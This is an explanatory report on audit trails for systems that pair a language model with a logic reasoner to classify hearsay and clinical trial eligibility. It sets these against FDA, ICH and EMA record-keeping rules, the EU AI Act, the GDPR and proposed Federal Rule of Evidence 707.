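# Audit Trails for Automated Classification in Evidence Law and Clinical Trial Eligibility

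## What the record is and which questions it may answer

Many institutions decide cases by applying a written rule to free text. A judge hears an account of some evidence and decides whether it meets the definition of hearsay, and a research nurse reads a patient's chart and decides whether the patient meets the entry criteria of a clinical trial. Software can now do a version of both jobs. An audit trail for such software is a time-ordered record from which someone else can reconstruct how the software reached a decision and who or what acted along the way.

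The design of the software limits what records a hospital or litigant can keep, whatever the law requires. In the simplest design, a large language model (an AI system trained on text, of the kind behind chatbots) receives the rule and the case and returns a verdict, often with a paragraph of reasons. In a design with more steps, the model only turns the text into short formal statements. The software stores these statements, and a separate logic program applies the rule to them.

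### From source text to decision

*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes the longer route in full and tests it on hearsay, clinical trial eligibility and a task from the scientific literature. Before any case arrives, an expert writes an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes, properties and rules. In the hearsay ontology, "statement" is a class, "hearsay" is a subclass of it, and "introduced for this legal issue" is a property that links a statement to an issue. These definitions make up the TBox (terminological box) and stay the same from case to case. The ABox (assertional box) holds what the system takes to be true of a particular case, and is empty until the system reads something.

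The extraction step fills the ABox. The language model receives the source text and the expert's plain-English description of each class and property. It first identifies the relevant things in the text, copies the words that refer to each one, and assigns each to a class. It then answers true or false for each property. The software stores the results as formal statements called assertions, such as "this statement was made out of court". The predicate is the part of an assertion that could also be true of other things, here "made out of court". Some predicates describe one thing and others relate two. The model also writes a stated reason for each assertion, usually a sentence or two of ordinary language that points to words in the text.

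The last step uses a reasoner instead of a language model. A reasoner is software that applies the written rule to the stored assertions (the ABox) and always gives the same result for the same input. If the assertions meet every condition of the rule, the reasoner places the case in the target class, such as "hearsay". Sadowski and Chudziak, who use an existing reasoner called Pellet, point out that any variation in the system's behaviour must come from the extraction step. The stated reasons do not affect the decision, because the reasoner applies the rule to the assertions alone.

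The same study includes two versions of the simple design for comparison. In one, the model receives four or five solved examples and answers directly. In the other, known as chain-of-thought prompting, it reasons step by step before it answers. The verdict need not follow from this written reasoning, even though the reasoning can resemble a list of assertions. A reviewer who disagrees with a stored assertion can correct it, run the reasoner again and see whether the decision changes, but striking out a sentence of the model's written reasoning doesn't show what the model would have answered without it.

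For a court, the argument for the longer route rests mostly on the record, because accuracy gives little reason to prefer either design for hearsay. Sadowski and Chudziak report F1, which combines the share of true hearsay items a system finds with the share of its hearsay verdicts that are right. Averaged over eleven models, the longer route scored 75.9% on hearsay, against 73.2% for solved examples alone and 76.4% for chain-of-thought. Its lead over solved examples was not statistically significant. Over all three tasks together, the longer route scored highest, with 79.8% against 75.2% for solved examples and 74.1% for chain-of-thought.

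The record makes uncertainty harder to express than a paragraph of prose does. If a chart gives no dose, an extraction step that must answer true or false can record that uncertainty only in the stated reason, which the reasoner does not use.

### Martin's nod

Rule 801 of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* defines hearsay as a statement that a person made other than while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. A statement can be spoken or written, or it can be a gesture that the person intended as an assertion.

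The condition about truth causes most of the difficulty. Hazy Research's *hearsay*, a page from the Stanford group that hosts a set of legal test questions for language models, explains it with a dispute over whether a man named Alex is a soccer fan. Alex's remark to his brother that he likes soccer is hearsay on that issue, because it helps only if it is true. His remark that Real Madrid is the greatest team in the world is not hearsay, because the fact that Alex said it is useful whether or not it is true.

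The test set is LegalBench, which Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) assembled with the help of legal professionals. In one of its hearsay items, the issue is whether Martin punched James, and the evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer on the scene asked him whether he had done it. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) describes an earlier version of their system and takes this item through every step. The model first identified the issue, the statement (the smile and nod) and the claim that the statement conveys (Martin punched James). It then found that five predicates held and gave a reason for each.

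| Assertion | The model's stated reason, in short |
|---|---|
| The smile and nod are a statement | Martin responded on purpose to a direct question |
| The statement was made out of court | It took place at the scene, with an officer |
| The statement asserts that Martin punched James | A nod to that question affirms it |
| A party introduces the statement for the disputed issue | The evidence serves to settle whether he did it |
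| The statement goes to prove the truth of what it asserts | The point is the punch, and not Martin's state of mind |

With all five in the store, the rule classifies the nod as hearsay. Guha and colleagues give the same label to a similar item, in which Angela testifies that Albert shook his head when she asked him about buying a knife.

The table makes two things about the example look more settled than they are, and the first is Martin's intent. The item describes what Martin did but not what he meant by it, so the first assertion is an interpretation. A nod is easy to interpret this way. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 801 Commentary*, written for a state rule with the same definition, counts nodding in agreement among "patently assertive" gestures. A smile alone would be harder. The advisory committee's notes to *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article* place the burden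 on the party who claims that the person intended an assertion, and resolve doubtful cases in favour of admitting the evidence.

The answer also depends on who Martin is. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when offered against that party. If Martin is the defendant and the prosecution offers his nod, the nod is not hearsay under the official rule, although the reasoner concluded that it was. The item does not identify the parties. Guha and colleagues deliberately kept the task narrow. Their test covers only whether there was a statement, whether someone made it out of court and whether a party offers it for its truth, and they leave the many exceptions to the hearsay rule for future work. The reasoner's verdict therefore means that Martin's nod is hearsay under that short test.

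### An invented trial

The trial and patient in the clinical example are invented. The eligibility task in Sadowski and Chudziak is to decide whether a sentence about eligibility follows from a trial's published criteria, for instance whether a ban on patients with claustrophobia also rules out people with an irrational fear of confined spaces. The task contains no patient charts, whereas a hospital screening for a trial has to apply the criteria to a person.

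Suppose a trial admits patients who are at least 18 and whose eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is at least 45. Patients must also have taken no anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting) in the past 7 days, except at a preventive dose. A 61-year-old patient's chart shows an eGFR of 52 from five months ago. It also contains a note that apixaban, an anticoagulant, was "stopped last week", but the note gives no dose.

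The patient meets the age criterion. The eGFR is above the threshold, but the result is old and the criteria don't specify how recent it must be. The apixaban note is less clear. If a doctor wrote it on the day of screening, and that day was a Wednesday, "last week" means three to nine days ago, so the last tablet may or may not have been taken within the 7-day limit. If the note was written before the screening visit, the tablet was taken earlier still. The missing dose matters just as much, because a preventive dose would make the patient eligible whatever the date. Leaving the kidney result aside, the patient is ineligible only if the last tablet was taken within the 7 days and at more than a preventive dose, which the chart neither confirms nor rules out.

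An extraction step that can store only true or false will record a definite value even when the chart doesn't support one. Suppose it stores "took an anticoagulant in the past 7 days" as true and "at a preventive dose" as false. The reasoner then excludes the patient, and the resulting ABox looks the same as one built from a chart that gives a date and a dose.

### Five questions about one record

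Sadowski and Chudziak write that for regulated fields their framework yields "a complete record of interpretive decisions". It does keep every answer that the extraction step gave. Someone who calls such a record auditable, though, could mean any of several things, and it helps to ask about them one at a time:

1. Is the record unaltered since the system wrote it?
2. Can someone else reconstruct the decision from it?
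3. Does the decision follow from the stored assertions?
4. Are the assertions true of the source text?
5. Do the stated reasons report what actually produced the assertions?

Each needs its own test, because a good answer to one is compatible with a bad answer to another.

Alteration means a change to the record after the system wrote it. If the excluded patient complains, and an employee then changes the stored dose or adds a more convincing reason, a reviewer needs a way to detect the change. An unaltered record may still have been wrong when the system wrote it.

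The record may also contain too little detail to be useful. If a hospital stored only the word "ineligible" and a paragraph of reasons, no outsider could reconstruct the decision, however secure the archive. Reconstruction requires the source text, the assertions, and the version of the rule that applied on the day. For example, an order of the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amends Rule 801, effective December 1, 2026. It removes the requirement that a witness's earlier inconsistent statement must have been given under penalty of perjury at a trial, deposition or similar proceeding to count as non-hearsay. The amendment does not change the definitions that decide the case of Martin's nod. But if a witness told the police one thing and the jury another, whether the earlier statement is classified as hearsay could depend on which version the reasoner had loaded.

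Whether the decision follows from the assertions is a question of logic, so the chart and the officer's account have no bearing on it. For the invented patient, the exclusion follows from the two stored assertions about apixaban. For Martin, "hearsay" follows from the five assertions under the short test, and it would still follow if that test were bad law. But a file can contain assertions that don't support the decision. For comparison, Sadowski and Chudziak also ran a variant in which the language model, rather than the reasoner, drew the final conclusion from the predicates it had extracted. The file from such a system could look much the same, and a reviewer would have to apply the rule again to find out whether the verdict followed from the assertions.

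Somebody has to check the assertions against the source to learn whether they match it. The invented patient's record fails this check because the chart does not support what the extraction step stored about the date and the dose. An assertion can also match the source without describing the patient's actual condition. "The chart shows an eGFR of 52" is correct even if the patient's kidneys have declined in the five months since. If the doctor's note is mistaken and the patient never stopped the apixaban, an assertion that repeats the note still matches the source.

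The question about stated reasons concerns faithfulness, which is whether a stated reason reports what actually produced the output. A reason can be sensible, and the assertion beside it correct, even if the reason did not lead to the assertion. In the full version of the reasons for Martin's nod, the entry for "introduced for the disputed issue" turns to the test for a different predicate, whether the evidence depends on the truth of what the nod conveyed. The assertion is still right, so it is unclear what produced it. Guha and colleagues wrote their hearsay items by hand and drew on exercises in casebooks and online, so a model's training data may have included near-copies of Martin's nod. The model could answer from memory and still write a reason about the officer at the scene. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that an explanation which fails to justify its extraction coherently can alert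 a human reviewer to a possible error. That seems right, but a model working from memory could also produce a coherent explanation, and a reviewer who has only that text cannot tell whether the answer came from memory or from the stated reason.

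## What regulators and courts ask of the record

A hospital that screens patients with a language model and a reasoner must follow record-keeping rules that regulators wrote mostly for people typing into databases, but an American judge who sorts evidence with the same kind of software has hardly any such rules. The European Union's AI Act will add logging duties for some systems from December 2027, and EU data protection law already entitles some people to an explanation. Almost all duties that mention logs or audit trails concern whether the record is intact and whether someone can reconstruct events from it. Other provisions require the record to be accurate, and they mostly depend on a person comparing it with its source.

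### Clinical trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates electronic trial records through 21 CFR Part 11, issued in 1997. Under paragraph 11.10(e), anyone who uses a closed system, in which the people responsible for the records also control access, must keep a secure, computer-generated audit trail. The trail must record the date and time of every operator entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record, and later changes must leave earlier entries visible. Users must keep the trail at least as long as the record it describes, which for a clinical investigator usually means until two years after the drug's approval, or two years after the study stops if no approval follows. The FDA may review and copy the trail. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit trail requirement, but its separate rules on which trial records to keep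 stayed in force.

The word "operator" suits a nurse who types "ineligible" better than a language model that stores forty assertions overnight. A hospital could argue that the operator is the employee who started the run, and that one entry for the whole run is enough. E6(R3) makes that argument harder to defend. It is the version of the good clinical practice guideline adopted in January 2025 by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common standards. E6(R3) defines an audit trail to include automated as well as manual actions. The trail should show the initial entry and any changes, who made them, when and, where applicable, why. Investigators and sponsors (the companies or institutions that run trials) both have to keep such records. Auditors, government inspectors and the monitors whom a sponsor sends to check a site's work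 all read them.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) has the most detailed list of what an audit trail should contain. It covers AI used for the "determination of eligibility" but leaves any AI-specific requirements to a possible future annex, so an eligibility classifier falls under the same general expectations as other trial software. Each entry in the trail should identify the field, the old and new values, the date and time, and the username, role and organisation of whoever made the change. Ordinary users must not be able to switch the trail off, and the system should log any deactivation by an administrator.

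For the invented patient on apixaban, the trail would begin when the extraction step stored "took an anticoagulant in the past 7 days" as true. Suppose a coordinator then phones the patient, learns that the last tablet was nine days ago, and changes the value to false. The trail must show both values, the coordinator's identity, the time and the reason. This documents the correction well but contains much less about the original mistake, because the guideline requires a reason for a change and not for a first entry. The European Medicines Agency expects data to be attributable to the person or system that generated them, which is a fair basis for storing the model's name and version. The guideline does not expressly require a pointer to the chart text behind the assertion.

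The trail must be in a form that investigators, sponsors and inspectors can all read and understand. They should also be able to export all of it as a data file and search for patterns across patients and sites. If the export from a store of assertions also links to the chart, a reviewer could find every patient for whom the model recorded a dose when the chart gave none. Inspectors get direct, read-only access to the system. The sponsor must never have exclusive control of the data, and investigators must be able to keep an independent copy.

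The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors and investigators to archive the trial master file, the collection of documents that shows how they ran the trial, for at least 25 years after the trial ends. Few hospitals could count on running the same language model 25 years later, so the stored file has to be understandable without it.

One provision of the guideline is poorly suited to an extraction step. Sites report each participant's data to the sponsor on an electronic case report form, and software should not fill in a field on that form unless the value derives from data already entered and nobody can edit it. The European Medicines Agency gives the example of body surface area calculated from height and weight. The guideline also permits validated transfers between systems, such as copying an eGFR of 52 from the laboratory's database to the form. Turning "stopped last week"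 into "yes" is neither a calculation nor a transfer, so a cautious hospital would keep the model's assertions in a separate store and have the investigator enter the answer.

Under the same trial guideline, data should also accurately represent the observations, and sites that copy data by hand should use checks such as entering everything twice. The investigator then signs to confirm, among other things, that the data are accurate. These measures assume that somebody has compared the entry with its source. An audit trail can record the signature but not how carefully anyone checked the entry.

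A site needs more than the classifier's file to prove that a participant met every criterion. E6(R3) requires investigators to keep source records with the pertinent observations on each participant, and monitors have to confirm that the site enrols only eligible people. FDA rules require a case history with supporting medical records for each person who receives the drug or serves as a control. In the hypothetical trial, the site would need a document showing the patient's age, a dated laboratory report for the kidney criterion, and a record showing the date and dose of the last apixaban tablet. A statement that the patient passed is a conclusion drawn from these documents and cannot replace them. If the chart doesn't give the dose, the site has to ask the patient or the prescriber and record the answer.

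Record-keeping duties are weaker for a patient the software wrongly excludes. The FDA's case-history rule applies to people who take part in the study, and this patient never does. Sites usually keep a screening log of the people they considered, but an entry with only a patient number and "anticoagulant" as the reason for exclusion would not show that the model guessed the dose.

### Logging under the AI Act

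The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* says that these systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider (the company that develops the system) monitor it after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation.

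Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as camera networks that match faces. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Logs for other systems must provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The provider of a hearsay classifier could argue that a log of runs, errors and software updates meets this standard. The better argument seems to be that software meant to apply a rule to facts is traceable only if the log contains those facts, but Article 12 doesn't settle the point.

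Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Market surveillance authorities can demand access. Six months is short for litigation, because a party who appeals a ruling a year later could find that the court had lawfully deleted the log, unless national rules on court files required the court to keep it.

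Technical standards may fill in the missing fields. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, was released as a draft international standard in 2025. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers only after the standard is final and the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

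The duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

Whether the Act would cover a hearsay classifier depends on who uses it. Annex III includes AI used by or on behalf of a judicial authority to help research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to particular facts. That description fits a classifier for Martin's nod almost exactly. The entry would cover a judge in Ireland, which has its own hearsay rule, but not a court in the United States. It wouldn't seem to cover a barrister who uses the same software to prepare objections, because a barrister is not a judicial authority. The Act also exempts listed systems that do not materially influence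 a decision, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A provider might argue that sorting statements is preparatory, but a hearsay ruling can decide whether the court hears the evidence at all.

The eligibility classifier is a harder case. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive essential public services, including healthcare, but a place in a trial is not obviously a healthcare service. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the classifier could also be high-risk if it counts as a medical device and an outside body has to assess it before sale. Trial-matching software might count as a device if its maker intends doctors to use it for treatment decisions, but might not if it only finds candidates for research. A hospital that built the tool for one trial could also rely on the Act's exemption for systems that exist solely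 for scientific research. The maker's stated purpose will probably matter more than how the software works.

A separate provision of the Act, Article 15, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and providers to declare that level in the instructions. This duty concerns performance across many cases, so a system could meet it and still have the wrong dose on file for a particular patient.

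### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a deployer's decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers systems listed in Annex III, with one exception, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If the eligibility classifier became high-risk as a medical device rather than through Annex III, its makers would have to build in logging, but the patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

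The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may entitle a patient to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by solely automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her credit insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet the requirement. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency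 believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

A reasoner is well suited to the court's suggestion. From the stored assertions and the rule, it can work out that the invented patient would have been eligible with a preventive dose, or if the last tablet had been more than seven days ago. A hospital could explain that to the patient in two sentences. But an explanation of how the rule treated the data does not have to include how a language model arrived at the data, so the patient would still not learn from it that the chart contained no dose, which is what the patient most needs to know in order to object.

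The phrase "actually applied" could extend the duty. If a hospital passed on a model's stated reason, and that reason did not reflect how the model reached its classification, the hospital would not be explaining the procedure it applied. However, the judgment concerned a credit score, and the court did not have to consider explanations that a language model writes about itself.

Article 15(1)(h) is harder to use for a clinical trial. If a nurse reviews each result, the decision may not count as "solely automated", although the same court held in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. It is also debatable whether missing a trial affects someone as much as being refused credit, though it might for a patient with no other treatment left. Member states can also limit the right of access when data is processed for scientific research.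 Martin would usually have to rely on law outside the GDPR, because a separate EU directive governs personal data in criminal proceedings.

The GDPR also imposes the most direct duty to keep stored facts accurate. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected. "Took more than a preventive dose" is a claim about an identifiable patient, who can demand a correction if it is false but must first find out that it is in the record.

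### Software that sorts evidence

American evidence law has no general logging duty comparable to Article 12, and it imposes almost no requirements on a classifier that only sorts evidence. A judge who consults a hearsay classifier before ruling on an objection is not admitting its output as evidence. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether evidence is admissible and need not follow the evidence rules in doing so, except those on privilege. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out that rule and a proposed amendment. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

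The amendment would add to the text a standard that the Supreme Court adopted in 1987, which requires the party offering evidence to show that the facts on which admissibility depends are more likely than not true. A stored value of "true" could mean a probability of 51% or 99%, and a judge who relied on it could not tell whether the model had applied anything like this standard. The judge could still disregard the classifier and rely on the lawyers' arguments. The evidence rules do not require the court to keep the assertions or disclose that it used the software.

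### Software output as evidence

When a party offers a classifier's output to a jury, what it must prove depends on why it is offering the output. Suppose a patient sues after being excluded from a trial, and the hospital offers the classifier's file as evidence. If the hospital only wants to show what the software decided on a certain day, it has to prove that the file is authentic. If it wants to show that the patient really was ineligible, it is using the file as it would an expert's opinion, and the file's reliability matters too.

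Authenticity is the easier test. Rule 901 requires enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can meet this requirement by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate in place of a live witness. Accuracy here is a condition for authenticity, and the standard of proof is low. In a draft note that Furman includes, the committee states that meeting Rule 901(b)(9) is not enough to make AI output admissible as the equivalent of expert opinion. English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer worked correctly, a presumption that drew wide criticism after the Post Office's Horizon prosecutions.

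Under Rule 702, the party who calls an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. A court that applied the last two requirements strictly to the apixaban file would want to know how often the extraction step misreads medication notes. It could also ask what facts supported a dose that the chart doesn't give. These questions come close to checking an assertion against its source, but the court would ask them only after somebody had raised the problem.

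Rule 702 applies to witnesses. If a doctor testifies and relies on the classifier, the court examines that reliance, but it is unclear whether the rule applies when an employee who merely pressed a button brings the printout. The hearsay rule probably does not help. As Furman explains, it exists because a party cannot cross-examine an absent speaker, and an AI process could not be cross-examined in any case.

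### Proposed Rule 707

The committee responded with a new rule, voting 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, an account by the law firm Proskauer. The Judicial Conference of the United States released the draft for comment that August in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025). *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a law journal article, reproduces the draft's main sentence, which applies when a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness. The court may then admit the evidence only if it meets the four requirements of Rule 702. The committee's example, according to Proskauer, was an AI diagnostic report used in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed something. The apixaban file would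 be similar.

Furman counts 59 written comments on the draft by the deadline. Of these, only three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) mentions more than 70 comments in its agenda for the May 2026 meeting.

Many objected that "machine-generated" was too broad, and others found the exception for "simple scientific instruments" vague. Some thought the rule premature, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties already offer AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. At a January hearing, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard the argument that machine opinions need their own standards instead of a vocabulary made for human experts. The committee's reporter, the law professor who drafts its proposals, answered that the same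 AI conclusion would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

The Washington Legal Foundation's filing, *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), raised the more basic objection that the draft rule would allow more of the unreliable testimony it was meant to keep out. The worry makes sense, because lawyers who now assume that they need an expert might treat the rule as permission to do without one.

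On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and revised the text instead. The revision addresses several of the objections. The rule now covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies, only in exceptional circumstances.

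The draft note accompanying the revision comes closest in these evidence rules to requiring an audit trail. Courts would review "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent evaluators had tested the system, and whether it had been validated in circumstances similar to the case. For a system with a reasoner, "reproduce" could mean running the rule again or having the model read the chart again. A party could therefore show the court that the reasoner's step reproduces perfectly while leaving the reading of the chart unexamined. An opponent who runs the model again and gets a different answer could use it in court, since the note suggests that parties could attack AI output with prior inconsistencies.

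The note advises courts to exclude a system's output in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But the party offering the output can avoid exclusion by having an expert show how developers trained the system and that its error rate is low. The committee would thus accept good average performance in place of an explanation of the individual result. That seems realistic for language models, though the patient with the missing dose would have only an overall error rate to challenge.

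Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The revised text would need a new round of public comment, and the committee first wanted to hear from technical experts in the autumn. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group of corporate and defence lawyers, proposed in its letter *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the symposium consider whether a party can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine.

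The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026 and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that an OpenAI lawyer on the panel did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in future. The working draft on fabricated evidence, a proposed Rule 901(c), would require a party to offer some evidence that an item was fabricated before the other side has to prove it authentic under a higher standard. According to Brinsa, the committee's reporter has proposed warning signs including inconsistent timestamps, missing metadata and gaps in the chain of custody. A party who suspects a forged audit trail would look for much the same signs.

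Rule 707 remains a draft, and its prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. For now, a party who offers a classifier's output without an expert can argue that the output need only satisfy Rule 901, and the other side can argue that Rule 702 should apply by analogy.

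### The duties and the five questions

The provisions on audit trails and logs mostly concern integrity and reconstruction. Provisions on the truth of facts are less rare than this suggests, but they rely on a monitor comparing a form with a chart, a patient demanding a correction, or a judge ruling that a conclusion lacks sufficient data. None requires the extraction step to prove each assertion when storing it. Coverage is weakest for stated reasons, since no text requires anyone to test whether a model's stated reason is the real one. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling comes closest. In the table, "indirectly" means that a duty is relevant to the question but does not directly address it.

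| Duty | Is the record unaltered? | Can someone reconstruct the decision? | Does it follow from the assertions? | Are the assertions true of the source? | Are the stated reasons the real ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Yes | Yes, for operator entries and changes | No | No | No |
| ICH E6(R3) | Yes | Yes, including automated actions | Indirectly, through validation of the software | Yes, through source records and monitoring | No |
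| European Medicines Agency guideline | Yes | Yes, field by field | Indirectly, through validation of the software | Yes, through checks and the investigator's signature | No |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (logs) | Indirectly, through the duty to keep logs | In part, with no fields listed for these uses | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | In part, for the main elements of the decision | Indirectly | No | Indirectly |
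| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | No | In part, for the procedure actually applied | Indirectly | Indirectly, by helping people find errors | Indirectly |
| GDPR, Articles 5(1)(d) and 16 | No | No | No | Yes, for personal data | No |
| Rule 901(b)(9) | Indirectly, through authentication | No | Indirectly, through the system's general accuracy | Indirectly, through the system's general accuracy | No |
| Rule 702 | No | Indirectly | Yes, as reliable application of a method | In part, as sufficient facts or data | Indirectly |
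| Rule 707 (revised draft) | Indirectly, through review of what the system deletes | Yes, as a factor for the court | Yes, as reliable application of a method | In part, as sufficient facts or data | Indirectly |

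## Deciding whether the task can be put into rules, and writing them

The five questions about a record don't test whether the written rule is right. If the rule is wrong, a record can be unaltered, complete, and true, state the actual reasons for a decision, and still support a wrong decision. Before any case arrives, someone has to judge whether written conditions can settle such cases and, if they can, write them.

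Programmers have been translating law into logic since the 1970s, when L. Thorne McCarty's TAXMAN system reasoned about American tax law. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Fariba Sadri, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act 1981 in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. As Simpson, Kozak and Doake recount in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), that program showed that a computer could execute a statute with its routes, exemptions and overrides. The Act makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent is a citizen or is settled there. In Prolog this can be written as two rules with the same conclusion, one for each kind of parent. The conclusion holds if all the conditions of either rule are met. The classifiers for hearsay and trial eligibility keep this design and use a language model to supply the facts.

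### When a rule can decide the case

Sadowski and Chudziak set two conditions for using their method. The task must break down into separate predicates that a model can extract from text, and a logical formula over those predicates must fully determine the class.

Hearsay can be put into rules, at least on paper, because Rule 801 defines it. Trial criteria usually can be too, but a protocol might exclude anyone the investigator considers unsuitable. That exclusion is easy to write as a predicate, but no model can extract it from a chart in which the investigator has not yet written anything.

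To see what happens when a task fails, Sadowski and Chudziak tried their method on upper respiratory tract infection, using cases from DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset. The predicates were symptoms and items of patient history, which are easy to extract. The method scored an F1 of 0.145, while models given a few solved examples and no rule scored 0.979.

The extraction step identified the predicates correctly according to the diagnostic criteria, so it did not cause the errors. The criteria describe symptoms that patients with the infection tend to have, but patients with other illnesses have many of the same symptoms. Suppose that 100 patients all have a cough, a sore throat and a runny nose, and that 60 of them have the infection while 40 have something else. A rule based on those three symptoms must put all 100 in the same class, so it will misclassify either 40 or 60 of them, however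 accurately the model extracts the symptoms.

Sadowski and Chudziak conclude that the true boundary is statistical and that no logical rule can express it. Their result suggests a narrower conclusion, that the descriptions contained almost everything needed to tell the cases apart but the rule did not use it. The solved-examples method scored 0.979 from the same descriptions, and it would have failed too if patients with identical descriptions often had different diagnoses. A different rule, perhaps one that adds up points for each symptom, might have done much better.

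Either way, nobody could have found the problem by reading a single file. Each file would have listed symptoms the patient had, followed by a valid derivation and often a wrong diagnosis. The fault can be found only by running the rule on many cases with known answers. Preferably, a person should have checked the predicates by hand, because if they are right and the decisions are still poor, the rule is wrong.

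### The hearsay rule, condition by condition

Sadowski and Chudziak write the hearsay rule as five conditions joined by "and" (the symbol ∧), with an arrow that leads to the conclusion:

`Statement(s) ∧ OutOfCourtStatement(s) ∧ hasAssertion(s, a) ∧ introducedForLegalIssue(s, l) ∧ provesTruthOfAssertion(s, l) → Hearsay(s)`

Here *s* is the act or words in evidence, *a* is the claim they convey, and *l* is the disputed issue. If any condition is missing, the rule does not produce "hearsay", and the software reports the case as not hearsay.

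The **statement** condition excludes conduct that asserts nothing. People who open their umbrellas are not usually asserting that it is raining, so their conduct is not a statement even if a party uses it to prove rain. In this ontology, however, the condition adds little as a separate check, because every "out-of-court statement" is by definition also a "statement". If the model wrongly marks the umbrellas as an out-of-court statement, the reasoner will infer that they are a statement too.

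**Out of court.** Sadowski and Chudziak tell the model to check whether the person spoke during the current trial or hearing, and say it can look for cues such as "told his brother" versus "testified in court". The "testified in court" cue gives the wrong answer for testimony from an earlier trial, which counts as out of court because Hazy Research's definition covers every statement made outside "the trial or hearing in question".

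The "has an assertion" condition records what the statement claims, such as "Martin punched James", so that a reviewer can compare the claim with the disputed issue.

**Introduced for the legal issue.** This part of the record links the evidence to the point in dispute. Every LegalBench item supplies both an issue and a piece of evidence, so the answer is almost predetermined on the test set.

Most of the legal judgment in classifying hearsay goes into deciding whether a statement is offered to prove the truth of what it asserts. Sadowski and Chudziak give two examples that differ only on this element. In the first, a witness testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town, which is offered to prove that Tom was in town. In the second, Arthur told Bill in English that he thought Mary had robbed the bank, which is offered to prove that Arthur knew English. Both are out-of-court assertions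 that a party has introduced to help prove an issue. Susan's remark is hearsay, but Arthur's is not, because it helps to prove that he knew English whether or not Mary robbed the bank.

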